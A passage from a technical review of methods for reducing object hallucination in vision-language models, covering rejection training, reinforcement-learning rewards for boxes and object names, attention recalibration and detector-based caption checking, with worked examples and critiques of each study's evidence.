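In ordinary box training, the described object is usually in the image, so a model sees few examples where it should not draw a box. *PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added examples of absent objects, for which LLaVA 1.5 had to output a special rejection token. For objects that were present, a separate network drew a mask and a box.

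Writing boxes as text helped only slightly. On adversarial POPE questions, the 7B model scored 78.2% without boxes and between 79.2% and 80.6% with different kinds of box text. The full system scored 82.3%. It also beat the baseline in the random setting (86.6% against 83.3%), so it hadn't just become more cautious.

Another of their tests suggests that the rejection examples mattered more than the boxes. It used questions with a false premise, such as what breed a dog is when there is no dog in the picture. Human raters scored the model 2.0 out of 100 without the drawing network, 9.9 with masks and boxes, and 33.2 once it could also reject objects.

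This is better evidence than Geigle and colleagues had that models wrongly confirm fewer objects. But the main tests used questions instead of captions, and none compared rejection training with and without boxes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also show that attention became more concentrated on relevant areas of the image, although, as with older captioners, that doesn't show what the answer depended on.

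### Rewarding the right location

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to improve localisation. The model writes several responses to the same input, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The simplest location reward is 1 if the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, and 0 otherwise. *GuirlVG* (2025) describes this reward for finding items in screenshots. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) uses a graded version, which averages each predicted box's highest IoU with any true box. It adds this score to separate rewards for the correct answer, the correct format, and a correct answer after re-examining the evidence.

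Adding the rewards has the same weakness as adding the losses. If a model infers "toothbrush" from the sink and then boxes the toothbrush correctly, it earns the full reward for both the name and the box. To penalise this, the reward would have to depend on what the model does when the toothbrush is missing.

A model can learn to draw better boxes without any reward for their position. In *GRIT*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained two small VLMs on only 20 questions. The reward depended on the answer, the format, whether the reasoning contained at least one box and, for counting questions, the number of boxes. On questions about spatial relations, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 49.5% correctly when asked directly before training and 72.9% after training. The trained model's boxes had an average IoU of 0.33 with the true ones, compared with 0.12 when the untrained model reasoned step by step.

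Both the answers and the boxes improved, but the model may have learned the two skills separately, without using one for the other. On another dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples gave slightly more correct answers than Fan and colleagues' method (64.6% against 62.8%) and almost equally good boxes. A more direct test would replace the model's box with a wrong one halfway through its response and check whether the answer changes.

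#### Rewarding the word itself

Other rewards apply to object names. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such a reward for a model that explains where a photograph was taken. An object detector gives a confidence score for each object named in the explanation, and the reward is the average score multiplied by the overlap between the named objects and a reference list. Suppose the model names a sink (0.9) and a toothbrush (0.2), but the reference lists only the sink. The average is 0.55 and the overlap is one half, so the reward is 0.275, compared with 0.9 if the model had named only the sink.

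Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, train the model without using object locations. They reward an F1 score for the named objects, which falls when the caption names absent objects or leaves out present ones, because a model rewarded only for avoiding absent objects could name fewer objects. A second term keeps the model close to its original word probabilities.

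With InstructBLIP, this reduced hallucination by up to 41% on COCO and 29% on Visual Genome, another set of annotated photographs. The comparison with Geigle and colleagues isn't exact, since the models and tests differ, but it suggests that rewarding a model for the right words can reduce wrongly named objects more than training it on boxes. The result also doesn't show whether the model's boxes are accurate and, like CHAIR, doesn't distinguish recognising a toothbrush from guessing it correctly.

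### Adjusting attention while the caption is written

Some methods need no further training. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) change a model's attention to the image before it writes each word (*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*). They assume that most attention heads in a layer attend to relevant parts of the image and a few attend to irrelevant ones.

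Let $E_{h,i}$ be the raw attention score of head $h$ for image token $i$. For each image token, the method takes the median size of the scores across the heads, $C_i$, and their standard deviation, $S_i$. It then raises the score of each head according to how far the head departs from the median:

$$M_{h,i} = \min\left(1, \frac{\big|\,|E_{h,i}| - C_i\,\big|}{S_i}\right), \qquad \hat{E}_{h,i} = E_{h,i} + \alpha_i\, C_i\, M_{h,i} .$$

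The strength $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.25 and 0.80 and is highest where the heads disagree most.

Suppose five heads give a toothbrush patch scores of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 0.3. The median is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.82. At a strength of 0.8, the last head's score rises from 0.3 to 2.06, while the score of 2.4 rises only to 2.83. The scores then become weights that sum to one, so patches whose scores rise less lose some of their weight.

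The test used 500 COCO photographs and four models from 2023. The last column isn't in the paper. We estimated it from the F1 scores, assuming that precision in those scores is the share of named objects that are present.

| Model | Hallucinating captions | F1 | Present objects mentioned (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% → 20.4% | 76.7 → 76.4 | 70% → 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.8% → 21.2% | 78.2 → 77.5 | 72% → 66% |
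| Shikra-7B | 57.6% → 20.0% | 75.3 → 74.8 | 68% → 62% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8% → 19.2% | 71.1 → 70.4 | 60% → 56% |

This is a large reduction in mentions of absent objects, and the method adds only about 8% to the running time. Xu, Ding and colleagues describe the captions as equally rich because F1 hardly changed. But precision rose a lot, so the captions must have mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. At higher strengths, F1 fell sharply. The researchers also chose which layers to change by comparing hallucination rates, apparently on the same 500 photographs, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

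The method has no information about where the objects are. If four of five heads attend to the sink when the model is about to write "toothbrush", the method shifts the fifth head's attention towards the sink, even if that head was attending to the toothbrush. The researchers mention a similar problem as future work, which is that a minority of heads may correctly pick up secondary details.

They also tried lowering the scores of background patches directly. At the strongest setting, 41.4% of captions contained an absent object, about twice as many as with the normal method. They suggest that the model needs the background as context and falls back on the language prior without it. If so, removing contextual cues could cause hallucinations as well as prevent them, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. It also has no test of the model's boxes and no test that removes a correctly named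 object.

### Checking the caption with a detector

In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and check its caption with a separate object detector. To check "toothbrush", they give the detector four queries: "toothbrush", "a photo of toothbrush", "an image containing toothbrush" and "toothbrush in the scene". If the image does contain a toothbrush, they expect the detector to find it in the same place each time.

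For each query, the detector returns boxes with scores between 0 and 1. The average of the four top scores is the semantic support, $S_{\text{sem}}$. The method then links top boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5 and takes the largest linked group. The spatial support is

$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \, u \, \bar{d} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the four queries in the group and $u$ is the average IoU between its boxes. $\bar{d}$ measures how clearly each top box beats the runner-up, and is 0.5 if they tie. The final score is $\sqrt{S_{\text{sem}}\, S_{\text{spa}}}$.

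Suppose the average top score is 0.5, three of the four boxes overlap with an average IoU of 0.8, and $\bar{d}$ is 0.7. The spatial support is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the final score is 0.46. If the four boxes were all in different places, the method would set both $\rho$ and $u$ to 1/4, and the final score would be 0.15. When the score is below a threshold, the method deletes the object from the caption. For a yes-or-no question, it shifts the model's answer towards "yes" or "no".

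The table gives results for captions of 500 COCO photographs and the average accuracy on POPE questions from three datasets.

| Model | Hallucinating captions | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 32.8% | 90.3% → 88.5% | 79.9% → 83.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.0% → 36.0% | 80.3% → 88.1% | 67.8% → 80.8% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 32.0% → 19.4% | 76.1% → 85.8% | 64.8% → 77.2% |

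Ren and colleagues ran a control that most studies of this kind lack, deleting the same number of objects at random from LLaVA's captions. After random deletion, 43.4% of the captions still contained an absent object, compared with 32.8% for the full method. The detector therefore helped to choose which objects to delete.

However, agreement about location contributed little to this. Using only the average detector score, without checking where the boxes were, brought the figure to 33.0%. With the full method, a slightly smaller share of the named objects were absent from the image (8.2% against 8.8%).

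The method also removed objects that were in the images. It rejected 464 claims in LLaVA's captions, although the researchers labelled only 373 as hallucinated. Even if all 38 claims with unclear labels were wrong, at least 53 of the rejected objects were present. The true number is probably higher, since a third of the captions still named an absent object afterwards. On one set of adversarial questions, a moderate setting corrected 240 wrong answers and introduced 109 new errors.

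The four queries all go to the same detector, so they aren't independent checks. If the detector mistakes a comb for a toothbrush, it may repeat the mistake in all four queries, in the same place. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring objects and background textures can also produce high scores, so the detector may itself rely on the sink.

Even a perfect detector would not change why the model names an object. If LLaVA writes "toothbrush" because of the sink, and the photograph does contain a toothbrush, the detector finds it and the caption stays the same.
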